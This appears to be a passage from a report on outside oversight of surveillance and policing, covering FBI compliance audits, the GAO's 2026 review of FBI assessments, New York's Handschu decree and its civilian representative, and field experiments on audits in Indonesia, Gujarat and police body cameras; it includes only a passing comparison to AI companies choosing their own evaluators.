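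The auditors then checked 29 applications from eight field offices to see whether the problem was wider. The FBI could not find the Woods file for four of them, and the other 25 all had apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 per application on average. In the final audit, in 2021, the auditors counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedures across the 29 applications. They also reported that the Woods file was missing, destroyed or incomplete for about 180 of the more than 7,000 applications the court had approved since 2015. The rule was nearly 20 years old, and nobody had been thoroughly checking whether the FBI followed it.

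The Justice Department told the court about roughly 200 errors in the 29 applications, but considered only a few important enough to matter to a judge. A Woods file can show that a statement in an application has support, but not that the agent left out a fact that would have weakened the case. The inspector general found the omissions in the Page applications by reading more than a million documents and interviewing more than 100 witnesses, which no routine audit could do.

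### Searches for Americans' messages

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government has collected the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies and without individual warrants. The collection includes messages to and from Americans, and FBI staff could search it by an American's name, telephone number or email address. The rules required each search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A court opinion the government released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches on people at protests and on donors to a political campaign.

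The number of searches for Americans' information then fell steeply, according to the annual reports of the Director of National Intelligence.

| Year to the end of November | Searches using Americans' details, rounded |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 3 million |
| 2022 | 119,000 |
| 2023 | 57,000 |
| 2024 | 5,500 |

The first fall in searches followed changes to the software more than changes to the rule. Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's search system included Section 702 data by default, so agents often searched it without meaning to. After that, they had to select it, and they needed a lawyer's approval to search for 100 or more terms at once. The standard for a proper search stayed the same. One cyberattack investigation accounted for more than half of the 2021 searches, but the number fell by well over four-fifths even with those excluded. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82 percent of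 searches complied with the rules before the changes and 96 percent afterwards.

The last drop in the numbers came after Congress wrote tighter limits into law in April 2024, including a requirement that a supervisor or lawyer approve each search for an American beforehand. An internal change and the statute both seem to have reduced the numbers, but nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. In October 2025 the inspector general reported that the widespread improper searching of earlier years had stopped. However, the counts cover only what the FBI logged as searches. For a time, staff could also find Americans' messages with a filtering tool whose use the FBI did not log as a search.

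### GAO's 2026 report on assessments

The most recent large audit covers the assessments that Mukasey's guidelines created. Representatives Jamie Raskin and Nancy Mace requested it at the urging of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that is also suing for the FBI's records on assessments of protected speech. GAO finished the report in January 2026 and restricted its circulation, but the press soon obtained it, and Cato published it.

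GAO's figures cover about 127,000 assessments that the FBI both opened and closed between 2018 and 2024. Some 124,000 were Type I/II, which look into particular activities, people or groups, and 2,800 were Type III, which look for threats in a field office's area, according to Reason's *The FBI Bent Its Own Rules To Spy on 1100 Sensitive Targets* (2026). Agents turned about 14 percent of the Type I/II assessments and 6 percent of the Type III into investigations. An assessment is meant to find out whether there is anything to investigate, so the other 86 percent of Type I/II assessments were not necessarily improper. Agents closed 63 percent of those within 60 days.

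About 1 percent of the total involved journalists, religious organizations, politicians and other sensitive subjects. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using 'assessment' authority* (2026) put their number at over 1,000.

FBI staff reported about 160 substantial breaches of the assessment rules through the Bureau's self-reporting system in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. The Bureau's compliance unit compared these reports with the findings of FBI audits and concluded that staff were underreporting. GAO separately examined reviews by the Justice Department's National Security Division, whose lawyers visit about 15 field offices a year. The lawyers had read 988 Type I/II national security assessments and "information only" incidents, which are tips that the FBI decided not to pursue. About 5 percent lacked a sufficient authorized purpose, and about 7 percent involved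 methods that the rules did not allow.

If 5 percent of all 127,000 assessments lacked a proper purpose, that would be more than 6,000 cases. This figure is only an illustration, because the lawyers' sample included tips that never became assessments and left out ordinary crime. But even a rate of half a percent would mean about 600 cases, several times the total number of breaches that staff reported.

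The FBI's compliance staff choose subjects for special audits partly based on where people have reported problems, so if agents report few breaches, assessments may not be audited at all. An FBI compliance official told GAO that they knew of no other way to find breaches. In 2022 the Bureau also stopped recording which type of assessment each reported breach involved, which made the data less useful.

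Most of the breaches were modest. Agents in 24 of the 56 field offices used a forbidden method on an information-only tip between 2021 and 2024, most often by interviewing someone other than the person who had complained. Some breaches were more serious. In one office, the lawyers found that agents had based two assessments solely on activity protected by the First Amendment, which the guidelines forbid.

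The FBI did little with these findings. In 2023 the lawyers made the same recommendation about missing purposes to eight of the 15 offices they visited, but headquarters did not pass it on to the other offices. The Justice Department told GAO that it had seen no persistent problems or meaningful trends, but it could provide no analysis to support this. Until 2025 headquarters did not track whether offices had carried out the lawyers' recommendations. The FBI accepted GAO's three recommendations, which were to look for better ways to find breaches, decide who is responsible for following up, and share useful findings between offices.

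### What the files cannot show

Every audit described here depends on agents having written down what they did. In 2004, some FBI staff told the inspector general that colleagues might be avoiding paperwork by using unregistered "hip pocket" informants. These informants have no files, so a stricter rule could improve the audited figures while leading agents to leave their riskiest informants unregistered. If Jill Fields is right that supervisors in Los Angeles gave instructions face to face, an auditor there would have the same problem.

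Audits are also better at testing whether agents followed procedure than why they acted. When auditors found that 71 of 72 files stated a proper basis for opening a case, they learned that agents could write a justification that met the standard, but not why the agents chose those people over others. A file reveals less about motive when the threshold for opening a case is lower. An auditor can check specific facts, but an agent who opens an assessment for a bad reason can usually supply an authorized purpose.

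Audits found the exigent letters, the missing Woods files and the retroactive approvals, and the FBI changed its systems after several of these audits. But the Bureau itself decided what to do about the inspector general's 47 recommendations of 2005.

### The auditors' own position

An audit's credibility depends on the auditor's freedom to publish the findings, and the FBI's record suggests how much this matters. The Bureau's own staff found fewer than half as many informant violations as the inspector general did, and about a third as many violations involving national security letters. The staff's shorter checklists and lesser experience explain some of the gap, so it does not prove that they ignored violations. It does suggest that an agency's own counts of its violations are a lower bound.

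Inspectors general are more independent than the FBI's own inspectors, but that independence weakened in 2025. In January, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the notice or detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight sued. In September, Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the plaintiffs, reasoning that the President could give notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again.

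Her ruling shows that the notice rule is a weak barrier, because a president who ignores it may lose in court and still keep the result.

The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, who had led the reviews of the surveillance applications, was not among those dismissed. He left in mid-2025 to become inspector general at the Federal Reserve. The current inspector general can still read FBI files and publish findings from them, but works for a president who has removed other inspectors general without following the law. An inspector general might respond by avoiding the most sensitive subjects, and a count of published audits would not show which audits were never started.

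## The Handschu decree: police rules enforced by a court

An attorney general can change the FBI's guidelines alone, but since 1985 the New York police have needed a federal judge's approval to change their rules on political investigations. The people the police might watch also have permanent lawyers in the case, who can complain to the judge. Court oversight made the rules harder to rewrite, but it did not make the police follow them closely. In 2016, city auditors found that more than half of the extensions in a sample of investigations had come too late. By 2025 the police were meeting every deadline. They had installed automatic reminders, undergone the audit and added an outsider to their review committee, all within nine months, so it is hard to say which made the difference.

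### The lawsuit and the 1985 rules

In 1971 a group of activists sued the city over the police unit that watched political organizations, known as the Red Squad. The first plaintiff named in the complaint was Barbara Handschu, a lawyer and activist. The plaintiffs said the unit's use of informers, infiltration, interrogation and electronic surveillance discouraged people from expressing unpopular views and associating with one another.

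Charles Haight, the federal judge who approved the settlement and oversaw the case for more than 30 years, traced the unit back to an "Italian Squad" of 1904, which pursued a criminal group of Italian immigrants. He observed that one group after another had become a target since then (Haight, 2016, *Ruling on Proposed Settlement Agreement*).

In 1979 the court allowed the plaintiffs to represent everyone in the city who takes part in lawful political, religious, educational or social activity and might come under surveillance because of it. This class already includes any group the police start watching next, so the case has no natural end.

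The 1985 settlement had two main parts, according to a memorandum by the class lawyers that the New York Civil Liberties Union published (NYCLU, 2017). It let people and groups get copies of the files the police kept on them, and it set rules, the Handschu guidelines, for future investigations of political activity. The rules defined political activity as speech or association meant to maintain or change government policies or social conditions. Only one section of the police could investigate it, and only with specific information about a crime.

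A three-member board called the Authority oversaw this work. Two members were deputy police commissioners, and the third was a civilian whom the mayor appointed and could dismiss at any time. The police had to file their factual reasons with the Authority before starting, and they needed its approval to continue after 30 days (Kimball-Stanley 2016, *NYPD Blues*). Anyone who suspected they were under investigation could ask the Authority to look into it.

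Objectors complained that the two police officials could always outvote the civilian. Haight replied that he would not assume a mayor "would knowingly appoint a complaisant, silent booby" to a body whose work a court might review. The first civilian member was Harold Tyler, a former federal judge who had been deputy attorney general under Levi.

The two sides stayed out of court for the next 16 years, but this is only weak evidence that the police obeyed the rules, since people under surveillance seldom find out.

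### The court loosens the rules, 2003

In September 2002 the police asked Haight to relax the guidelines. They argued that the rules hampered terrorism investigations and cooperation with federal agencies, and that confining the work to one section was "an operational handicap". The class lawyers opposed any change. Early in 2003 Haight granted the request, writing that the old rules "addressed different perils in a different time." The police could now follow the guidelines that Attorney General Ashcroft had issued for the FBI in May 2002. The Authority lost its power to approve investigations and could only review records.

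At first Haight required the police to put the new guidelines in their patrol guide, the manual for officers, but did not make them part of his order, so for about six months they were close to ordinary internal rules. In February and March 2003, officers questioned people they had arrested at demonstrations against the Iraq war, in a way that seemed to disregard the guidelines. The class lawyers protested, and in August Haight wrote the guidelines into his order, saying that the events revealed "an NYPD in some need of discipline." This let the lawyers bring violations to him.

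This is the closest the case comes to a comparison of the same rules with and without court enforcement, but it is a poor test. The questioning happened within weeks of the change, when many officers may not have known the new rules. Nobody counted lapses before and after August.

The order had a clearer effect on rewriting the rules. When the FBI was allowed to open assessments in 2008, the New York police stayed under the 2002 standard, because any looser rule would have needed Haight's approval. In the earlier model's terms, the court had raised *K*, the cost of rewriting, but not enough to prevent the 2003 change, which took the police about five months.

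### Reports on the surveillance of Muslims

Like the FBI's rules, the 2003 rules let officers visit public places without a lead but limited what information they could keep from those visits. In August and September 2011, the Associated Press reported, based on interviews with 40 current and former members of the department, that undercover officers and informants had gathered information on Muslims when nothing pointed to a crime. The department's Demographics Unit studied whole Muslim communities. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the department eventually admitted that the unit's tactics had never produced a lead. The police disbanded the unit in 2014.

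Jethro Eisenstein, who had represented the class since 1971, took the articles to court in October 2011. He accepted that the visits might be within the rules and focused on the records. He also cited a police official's 2007 testimony to senators that officers should look at innocuous behavior, including constitutionally protected behavior, as a possible precursor to terrorism.

In February 2013, after the two sides had exchanged information, the class lawyers asked Haight to appoint a monitor and to forbid the police to keep such records or to infiltrate Muslim organizations without signs of crime. The police did not dispute the kind of conduct the lawyers described, but said the guidelines allowed it.

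If they were right, the press had exposed conduct that the court's 2003 rule change had made permissible. If the class lawyers were right, the police had been breaking a court order for years without the judge or the lawyers knowing until reporters found out. Haight never decided the question, because the parties settled. The settlement also covered a second suit, *Raza*, which Muslim New Yorkers, two mosques and a charity had filed in June 2013.

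The settlement, proposed in January 2016, would have created an 11-member committee of police officials, joined by a civilian representative, to discuss every request to open, extend or close an investigation. The city had at first refused any outsider. City Limits (2017) called the measures "pretty modest" and the committee "otherwise all-cop". While Haight was still considering the proposal, the city's inspector general for the police published an audit.

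### What the auditors found in 2016

The City Council created the inspector general's office in 2013 over the objections of Mayor Michael Bloomberg and the police. The office belongs to the city's Department of Investigation, which is separate from the police. For its 2016 report, *An Investigation of NYPD's Compliance with Rules Governing Investigations of Political Activity*, the office's staff read a random sample of Intelligence Bureau cases closed between 2010 and 2015. Nobody outside the police had reviewed such files this way before.

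The rules set a time limit for every investigation. A preliminary inquiry, which needs only information suggesting a possible crime, lasts 180 days, and a deputy commissioner can extend it by 90 days at a time. A full investigation needs facts that "reasonably indicate" a crime, and a terrorism enterprise investigation needs the same kind of facts about a group. Both last a year and can continue for a year at a time. Permission to use a "human source", meaning an informant or undercover officer, lasts 120 days.

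The auditors found that 53.5 percent of extensions of investigations came after the previous approval had expired, an average of 22 days late. About a quarter were more than 31 days late, although the officials who reviewed them met every month. For human sources, 57.3 percent of renewals were late, by an average of 31 days.

In a preliminary inquiry, the police can use informants against someone they do not yet reasonably suspect of a crime, so the rules require them to state why extending the inquiry is justified. None of the extensions the auditors read included such a statement. About 9 percent contained a stock admission that the request offered no new information. The police told the auditors that officials discussed the reasons at monthly meetings, but the minutes did not record them. The auditors were satisfied with the explanations that officials gave them afterwards.

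Requests to use human sources were supposed to describe the source's role in the investigation, but none did. Officers pasted in the same generic text, and for more than ten years virtually every application contained the same typing error, which no supervisor corrected. This was compliance only on paper, because the forms supervisors signed could not have helped them decide whether a particular undercover officer was necessary.

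The police did well on the most important question. Every file contained enough facts to meet the standard for opening the investigation, and the auditors saw no sign of improper motives. They found that more than 95 percent of the cases concerned Muslims or political activity associated with Islam, but drew no conclusion about that choice of targets.

### The police reply and the lawyers' dispute

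John Miller, the deputy commissioner for intelligence, answered the same day. In its reply, NYPD (2016), the department pointed out that the auditors had never asked whether officers investigated between an approval's expiry and its late renewal, so the auditors could not know that anyone had acted without authority. But the auditors reported that the police had confirmed their general practice was to continue under supervision when a deadline passed. Haight called Miller's argument "something of a quibble" and thought it fanciful that officers had stopped work in every case on the day the approval expired.

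Miller also said that the deputy commissioner usually gave approval aloud at the monthly meeting and signed the forms later. This could have made approvals look later than they were. But the auditors had also tested the police's own list of approval dates, which took minutes and emails into account, and by that list 55.8 percent of the extensions were late. The average delay was shorter, at 18 days.

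The department rejected the criticism of its generic text, saying that its extension requests set out in detail the facts that showed why more work was necessary. It argued that describing a human source's role as obtaining information was enough, and warned that more detail could endanger operations. It also noted that the rules did not prohibit boilerplate. But these forms went to senior officials who already knew the secrets, so security was a weaker reason to omit details than it would be in a public document.

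Miller also defended the focus on Muslims. He wrote that most plots against the city had come from people inspired or directed by groups such as al-Qaida.

The ACLU disputed the finding that the police had always had grounds to open a case. Lawyers for the ACLU and NYCLU, who had read police records during the lawsuits, said the police often had no valid reason to open or extend investigations of Muslims. The disagreement is partly about what the test measures. The auditors asked whether the facts stated in the file met a low standard, from the viewpoint of a "prudent investigator", and did not reinvestigate the cases. A file can pass this test even if an informant's account was false, or if the police would not have investigated a Christian who had said the same thing. The lawyers had clients and a case to win, and outsiders cannot check either conclusion because the records the lawyers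 relied on are mostly secret.

### The judge rejects a deal that both sides wanted

In October 2016 Haight refused to approve the settlement, even though both sides still supported it. The audit had shown that most police violations of the rules happened after an investigation had begun, but the new committee would discuss only requests to open, extend or close one. He thought the violations suggested "a systemic inclination" to disregard the guidelines.

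The proposed civilian representative was also weak. The representative could ask questions, give opinions and report a single violation to the police commissioner, who could respond as he saw fit. The representative could report to the judge only with evidence of systematic violations. After five years the mayor could abolish the position by giving the class lawyers 90 days' notice. The lawyers said they could use that time to rouse public opposition. Haight answered that this would make them lobbyists, whom the public could ignore, whereas a judge has to listen to lawyers.

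Some newspapers criticized the decision. The *New York Daily News* called the inspector general "dishonest", and the *Wall Street Journal* called his report "politicized". Eisenstein was pleasantly surprised by the decision and told *The Intercept* that his side had already "rolled the rock up the hill as far as we could take it."

Neither outside check could have achieved this alone. The inspector general could not compel the police to change anything, and they can still reject the office's recommendations. According to the New York City Department of Investigation (2026), they have rejected 47 on all subjects, about 17 percent of the total. The judge could refuse the settlement, but before the audit he had no independent count of violations.

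In March 2017 the parties returned with a stronger settlement. Haight (2017) approved it in *Ruling and Order on Proposed Revised Settlement Agreement*, saying that the earlier proposal had left the civilian representative "perilously close to a state of muzzled impotence". The changes in the rules since 1985 are easiest to see side by side.

| | 1985 | 2003 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least information needed for an inquiry beyond checking a lead | Specific information about a crime | Information suggesting a possible crime | The same, but it must be "articulable and factual" |
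| Who approves | Police, then the three-member Authority after 30 days | Police officials | Police officials, after the committee has discussed the request |
| Civilian's power | One vote in three on approval | One vote in three in reviews of records | No vote, but access to every request and to the judge |

The representative must be a lawyer who has never worked for the police. The representative must attend the monthly meetings, where concerns go into the minutes, and file an annual report with the court. The police commissioner must answer a complaint about an investigation within seven days, and if the answer is unsatisfactory, the representative can go to the judge.

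The 2017 rules introduced presumptive limits on the total length of an investigation: 18 months for a preliminary inquiry, three years for a full investigation and five for a terrorism enterprise investigation. The deputy commissioner can exceed them after consulting the committee.

The mayor can no longer abolish the representative's position alone. Since the first five years ended in 2022, the mayor has been able to ask the court to abolish it, and the court must agree if the representative's own reports show three years without systematic violations.

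### The civilian representative's reports

The first representative was Stephen Robinson, a former federal judge and senior FBI lawyer. In the *First Annual Report of the Civilian Representative* (2018), he compared his first year with 2016. The committee's discussions led officials to deny, defer or revise 14 requests, up from four. The average length of an investigation fell by 87 days to 340.5, though closing some old cases distorted this figure. The police gave him more access than the settlement required, including a pass to enter their offices unescorted.

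Robinson also reported that the police now had to attach any social media posts a request relied on, so that committee members could judge the posts. Requests also explained more clearly how the people named in them were connected.

Lawyers for the plaintiffs welcomed the report but had reservations, according to NYCLU's *Court Releases Report on NYPD Reforms after Landmark Muslim Surveillance Settlement*. Hina Shamsi of the ACLU thought Robinson was making a positive difference but pointed out that the police kept the number of investigations secret. Ramzi Kassem, a law professor who represented the Raza plaintiffs, found nothing in the report to suggest that the focus on Muslims had changed.

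Robinson's successor, the lawyer Muhammad Faridi, filed the latest report, the *Seventh Annual Report of the Civilian Representative*, in January 2026, eleven months after the end of the year it covers. Its findings are far more favorable to the police than the auditors' on the matters that both examined.

| | Auditors, cases closed 2010–2015 | Civilian representative, February 2024 to February 2025 |
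|---|---|---|
| Extensions of investigations | 53.5 percent late | All on time |
| Renewals of human sources | 57.3 percent late | All on time |
| Written reasons for extending a preliminary inquiry | Missing every time | No separate finding |
| Description of a human source's role | Missing every time | No separate finding |
| Grounds for opening | Sufficient in every file | No formal objections |

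Faridi made no formal objection to any investigation and saw no violation of the guidelines. He called the written requests "thorough and appropriate" and said the committee had reached agreement on each one. The deputy commissioner turned down no requests to open an investigation during the year. Faridi thinks this is probably because the police had learned from his earlier comments what a good request needs. If so, the outside check improves requests before the committee meets. But the record would look the same if a representative had gradually come to see cases as the police do, and the report alone is not enough to rule that out.

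### What the perfect score leaves out

Faridi based his findings about deadlines on police data and briefings by a police lawyer. Unlike the auditors, he did not sample files and check the dates against the signatures. But the change of source cannot by itself explain the improvement, because in 2016 the police's own dates also showed that most extensions were late.

An extension can be approved on time without being justified. The terrorism enterprise investigations that closed during the year had lasted 3,949 days on average, almost eleven years and more than twice the presumptive limit. Closed preliminary inquiries had lasted 435 days on average. An inquiry of that length needs three extensions, each with a written explanation of why the police should continue without reasonable suspicion. In 2016 the police rejected the auditors' advice to make these explanations more specific. The annual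 report has to cover whether approvals were on time, but not whether the explanations gave real reasons.

New investigations and new approvals for undercover work each rose by 17 percent from the year before, but the underlying numbers are probably small. The report gives an average of 686 days for all closed cases. It says that no full investigation closed and suggests that only one terrorism enterprise case did. If so, the averages fit only if 13 preliminary inquiries also closed, for a total of 14 cases. With a caseload of that size, a 17 percent rise could mean seven new investigations instead of six, or 14 instead of 12.

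The committee also sees a case only after the police have a lead. The department buys software from outside companies to help generate leads and analyze social media, and community groups told Faridi they feared it might single out people of particular races or religions. The police said that, to their knowledge, it did not, but Faridi concluded that the police did not know enough about how it worked to be sure. The companies treat the software as proprietary, and the police have "very limited insight" into the keywords it may use. The representative can question everything in a request except the process that first drew attention to the person.

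The rules also do not cover everything that happens to the information afterwards. Faridi raised concerns that federal agencies might use police records to deport people for their political speech. In one case, the police gave Homeland Security investigators a sealed arrest record for what the investigators said was a money laundering inquiry, and the government then tried to deport the person. The police said the state court system had not marked the record as sealed. The city's Department of Investigation found that the police were working hard to follow local limits on helping immigration enforcement, but that some of their policies were unclear. The police accepted all seven of its recommendations.

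### Why the deadlines improved

The most direct explanation is software. On July 1, 2016, the Intelligence Bureau began using a tracking system that alerts staff when an investigation or a human source is due for renewal. Police lawyers improved their own spreadsheet of deadlines that September. The auditors' report appeared in August 2016, and the representative joined the committee after the March 2017 ruling.

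Other changes had begun earlier. The police say they noticed the late renewals in 2013 and from then on tried to bring each case to the committee in the month it was due. They reported a significant improvement but gave no figures. Bloomberg and his police commissioner left office at the end of 2013. The auditors published a single rate for cases that closed over six years, so their figures cannot show whether late renewals were already becoming less common. Monthly figures for late renewals from 2013 to 2018 would help separate the causes. A sharp fall in July 2016, for example, would suggest that the alerts were responsible.

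Even then, the alerts and the court case would be hard to treat as rival explanations. The police say they began planning the alerts in February 2016 to help them comply with the settlement proposed a month earlier. The lawsuit probably led to the software, which then did the most to keep the police to the deadlines from day to day.

An alert can remind an official that a renewal is due, but it can't assess whether the case deserves one. The changes Robinson described, such as attaching the actual posts, are better evidence that an outside reader made a difference, because no reminder would have prompted them. But that evidence comes from Robinson's own account of his first year as representative, and the police had promised better paperwork before he arrived.

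### Chicago and Memphis

How far a decree restrains an institution depends on how judges interpret it. In Chicago, the FBI settled the lawsuit *Alliance to End Repression* in 1981 by promising not to investigate people solely for activity the First Amendment protects. The plaintiffs argued that the passage on statements advocating crime in Attorney General Smith's 1983 guidelines broke this promise, and a trial judge blocked the passage in Chicago. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed in 1984. Judge Richard Posner's opinion held that the new wording did not violate the 1981 decree, partly because the government was unlikely to have agreed to tighter limits on the FBI in one city than in the rest of the country. New York's rules have contained nearly the same passage since 2003.

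A separate decree bound the Chicago police. In January 2001, eight months before the September 11 attacks, the same appeals court told the trial judge to loosen it at the city's request.

The written terms of the Memphis decree were stricter. In 1976 the city burned its police intelligence files while civil liberties lawyers were trying to preserve them. The lawsuit that followed, *Kendrick v. Chandler*, ended in a 1978 decree that barred the city from gathering "political intelligence". It received little attention until 2017, when the public learned that police had a list of people, many of them activists, who needed an escort inside City Hall. The ACLU of Tennessee then went to court to enforce the decree.

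In October 2018 Judge Jon McCalla found that the Memphis police had violated a 1978 consent decree. Officers had used a fake Facebook account under the name "Bob Smith" to befriend activists and follow their posts, and the department had circulated briefings on protests and their organizers. It had also failed to teach its officers what the decree required. McCalla appointed an independent monitor to oversee compliance.

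## Experiments and statistical studies of outside checks

The New York record cannot show which of several changes made the police meet their deadlines. Researchers can isolate the effect of a check by imposing it on some places at random and leaving similar places alone. Two such experiments, on village road builders in Indonesia and factories in India, found that outside audits improved conduct. The evidence on police cameras and court supervision of police departments is weaker and more mixed.

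### Raising the chance of an audit

In 2003, 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. They had grants from a national program financed by a World Bank loan, and a typical grant of about $8,800 exceeded a village's ordinary yearly budget. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, randomly chose 283 of the villages for a guaranteed audit. They learned of it after winning the money but before starting to build. The other 325 kept the usual 4 percent chance of an audit.

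Villages had to account for every rupiah, so stolen money had to show up as false spending. Olken's engineers dug ten samples out of each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team used this information to estimate what the road had actually cost, and counted the difference between that and the village's claimed cost as missing money. Some sand blows away or sinks, so the team built four short test roads, where they knew nobody had stolen anything, to measure the normal loss.

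In villages with the usual chance of an audit, about 28 percent of spending on the main road materials and labor was missing, compared with about 19 percent in villages that expected an audit. The estimate is imprecise. In one version of the analysis, which compares only villages in similar districts, the reduction falls from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8 and could be due to chance. When culverts and other small structures are included, the reduction is about nine points in every version.

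The expectation of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audits themselves. Auditors visited some villages during construction and the rest only afterwards, and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. The engineers had also finished measuring before the last round of audits.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Auditors could still miss theft, so *p*, the chance of detection in the earlier model, remained below 1. They found something wrong in 90 percent of villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept their expense ledger properly, and 38 percent had mishandled the bidding for supplies. Such findings seldom prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The main penalties were embarrassment, because the auditors read their results aloud at an open village meeting, and perhaps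 defeat at the next election. In audited villages where the head faced reelection within two years, Olken estimated that about 6 percent was missing.

Villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' paperwork checklist had 5.5 percentage points less money missing, but the auditors' scores for the road itself did not predict theft. This is some reason to take the FBI's missing approvals and late reviews seriously, although nobody has an equivalent of the road samples to test whether those lapses are linked to misuse of the FBI's powers.

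Some misconduct may also have shifted to hiring for the road work, which auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get a paid job on the road, when the average household's chance was 30 percent. Olken suspects that officials were replacing theft with favors, but relatives may have been more reliable workers.

Olken also tested whether the public could act as a check. In some villages, staff handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in others they added anonymous comment forms to the invitations. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but neither method measurably reduced the total amount missing. Invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had the same personal reason to ask about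 materials such as gravel. People under secret surveillance have even less chance to act as a check.

### Who pays the auditor

The auditors on Java worked for the government, but in many industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. The Indian state of Gujarat adopted this arrangement for factories in 1996, when its High Court required the more polluting ones to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

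Plants nevertheless reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, when doing the work properly at a textile factory, the most common type, cost about $800. Auditors at that price were probably not taking all the measurements. To test a different arrangement, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of the plants had audits under new terms:

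- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- the auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20 percent of the readings again;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the colleges' earned more, up to about $1,050, and the least accurate earned about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, that fell just below the legal limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it).

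| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| New system | 39 percent | 14 percent |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the particulate limit, but the colleges' measurements showed that 59 percent were. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new terms cut that false reporting by about 80 percent.

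The reform worked by changing auditors' incentives. Plants could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one, so a reputation for leniency stopped bringing in business. The flat fee covered the cost of real measurements and did not depend on the results. Repeat visits made it risky to invent numbers, and the bonus rewarded accuracy. Readings at the reformed plants rose sharply when the bonus began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomize it separately.

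Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new terms, so selecting more honest auditors cannot explain the result.

The truthful reports then led plants to pollute less, because the regulator could act on them. The regulator rarely used its harshest measures against plants slightly over the limit, but when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, more than 70 percent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, and they made nearly all the reductions. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions in water pollution, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

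Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the fall in pollution. When they capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warned that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. An AI company that picks and pays its own outside evaluators has the same power over them as the Gujarat plants had over their auditors.

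### Who controls the record

Body-worn cameras are supposed to restrain police officers by recording what they do, but officers often decide when to record. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, reanalyzed ten randomized experiments to see whether that choice mattered. The experiments compared shifts with and without cameras. On average, the cameras had no effect on the rate of recorded use of force, which fell at some sites and rose at others.

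The instructions told officers to record every encounter on camera shifts and none on the other shifts. The researchers used preset criteria to sort the sites by how well officers had followed these instructions. Where officers followed them, the rate of force was 37 percent lower on camera shifts. Where officers chose when to record, it was 71 percent higher. At the remaining sites, where officers used their own judgment only on the other shifts, there was no discernible difference.

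These figures fit the idea that recording restrains people only if they cannot switch it off. But the experiments assigned only the cameras at random, and officers decided whether to follow the protocol. A department whose officers follow it probably also supervises them more closely in other ways, which could affect how they respond to cameras. Officers may also abandon the protocol on the shifts that turn violent. Setting the criteria in advance made it harder to pick a favorable comparison but could not remove these differences, and each group contained only three or four sites.

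David Yokum and colleagues reported in 2019 on a larger trial in Washington, D.C., which randomly assigned cameras to some of more than 2,200 officers. They found no detectable effect on the use of force or on civilian complaints. Washington's officers may already have behaved well enough for cameras to make little difference. It is also possible that footage restrains officers only if someone outside the chain of command watches it.

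### Court supervision of police departments

No randomized experiment has tested federal court oversight of police departments. Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to sue local forces that show a pattern of unlawful conduct, usually after an investigation that follows a notorious incident. An investigation can end in no action, a letter of advice that the police department may ignore, or a consent decree. If there is a decree, the court often appoints a team to monitor compliance.

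Goh (2020) compared deaths caused by the police from 2000 to 2016 in more than 900 departments, 36 of which had experienced some federal intervention. Official counts miss about half of these deaths, so she used a database that researchers compiled from press reports and public records.

| Federal action | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Investigation | 27 percent fewer |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | 29 percent fewer |
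| Consent decree without a monitor | No significant change |
| Letter of advice | 85 percent more |

The pattern fits the theory of detection, since without a monitor the judge has no regular source of information about breaches of the decree. Goh suggests that departments may have seen a letter as only a mild punishment.

The figures are less reliable than they look. The 36 departments are spread over several kinds of intervention, with few in each, so a handful of cities could account for the 85 percent. The Justice Department also chose which departments to investigate, often after an unusually bad period, when deaths might well have fallen anyway. Courts did not assign monitors to decrees at random either. President George W. Bush's administration preferred letters to decrees, so comparing the two partly means comparing different years.

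Critics of federal oversight argue that officers under scrutiny stop doing useful work and crime rises. The strongest support for this argument came in 2020 from Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, who estimated that investigations opened after viral incidents of deadly force in five cities led to almost 900 extra homicides. They linked the rise to a sharp drop in police activity. When no viral incident came first, they found that the amount of policing did not change and crime fell. Since the legal procedure was the same in both groups, this suggests that public anger or the officers' reaction to it caused the extra homicides.

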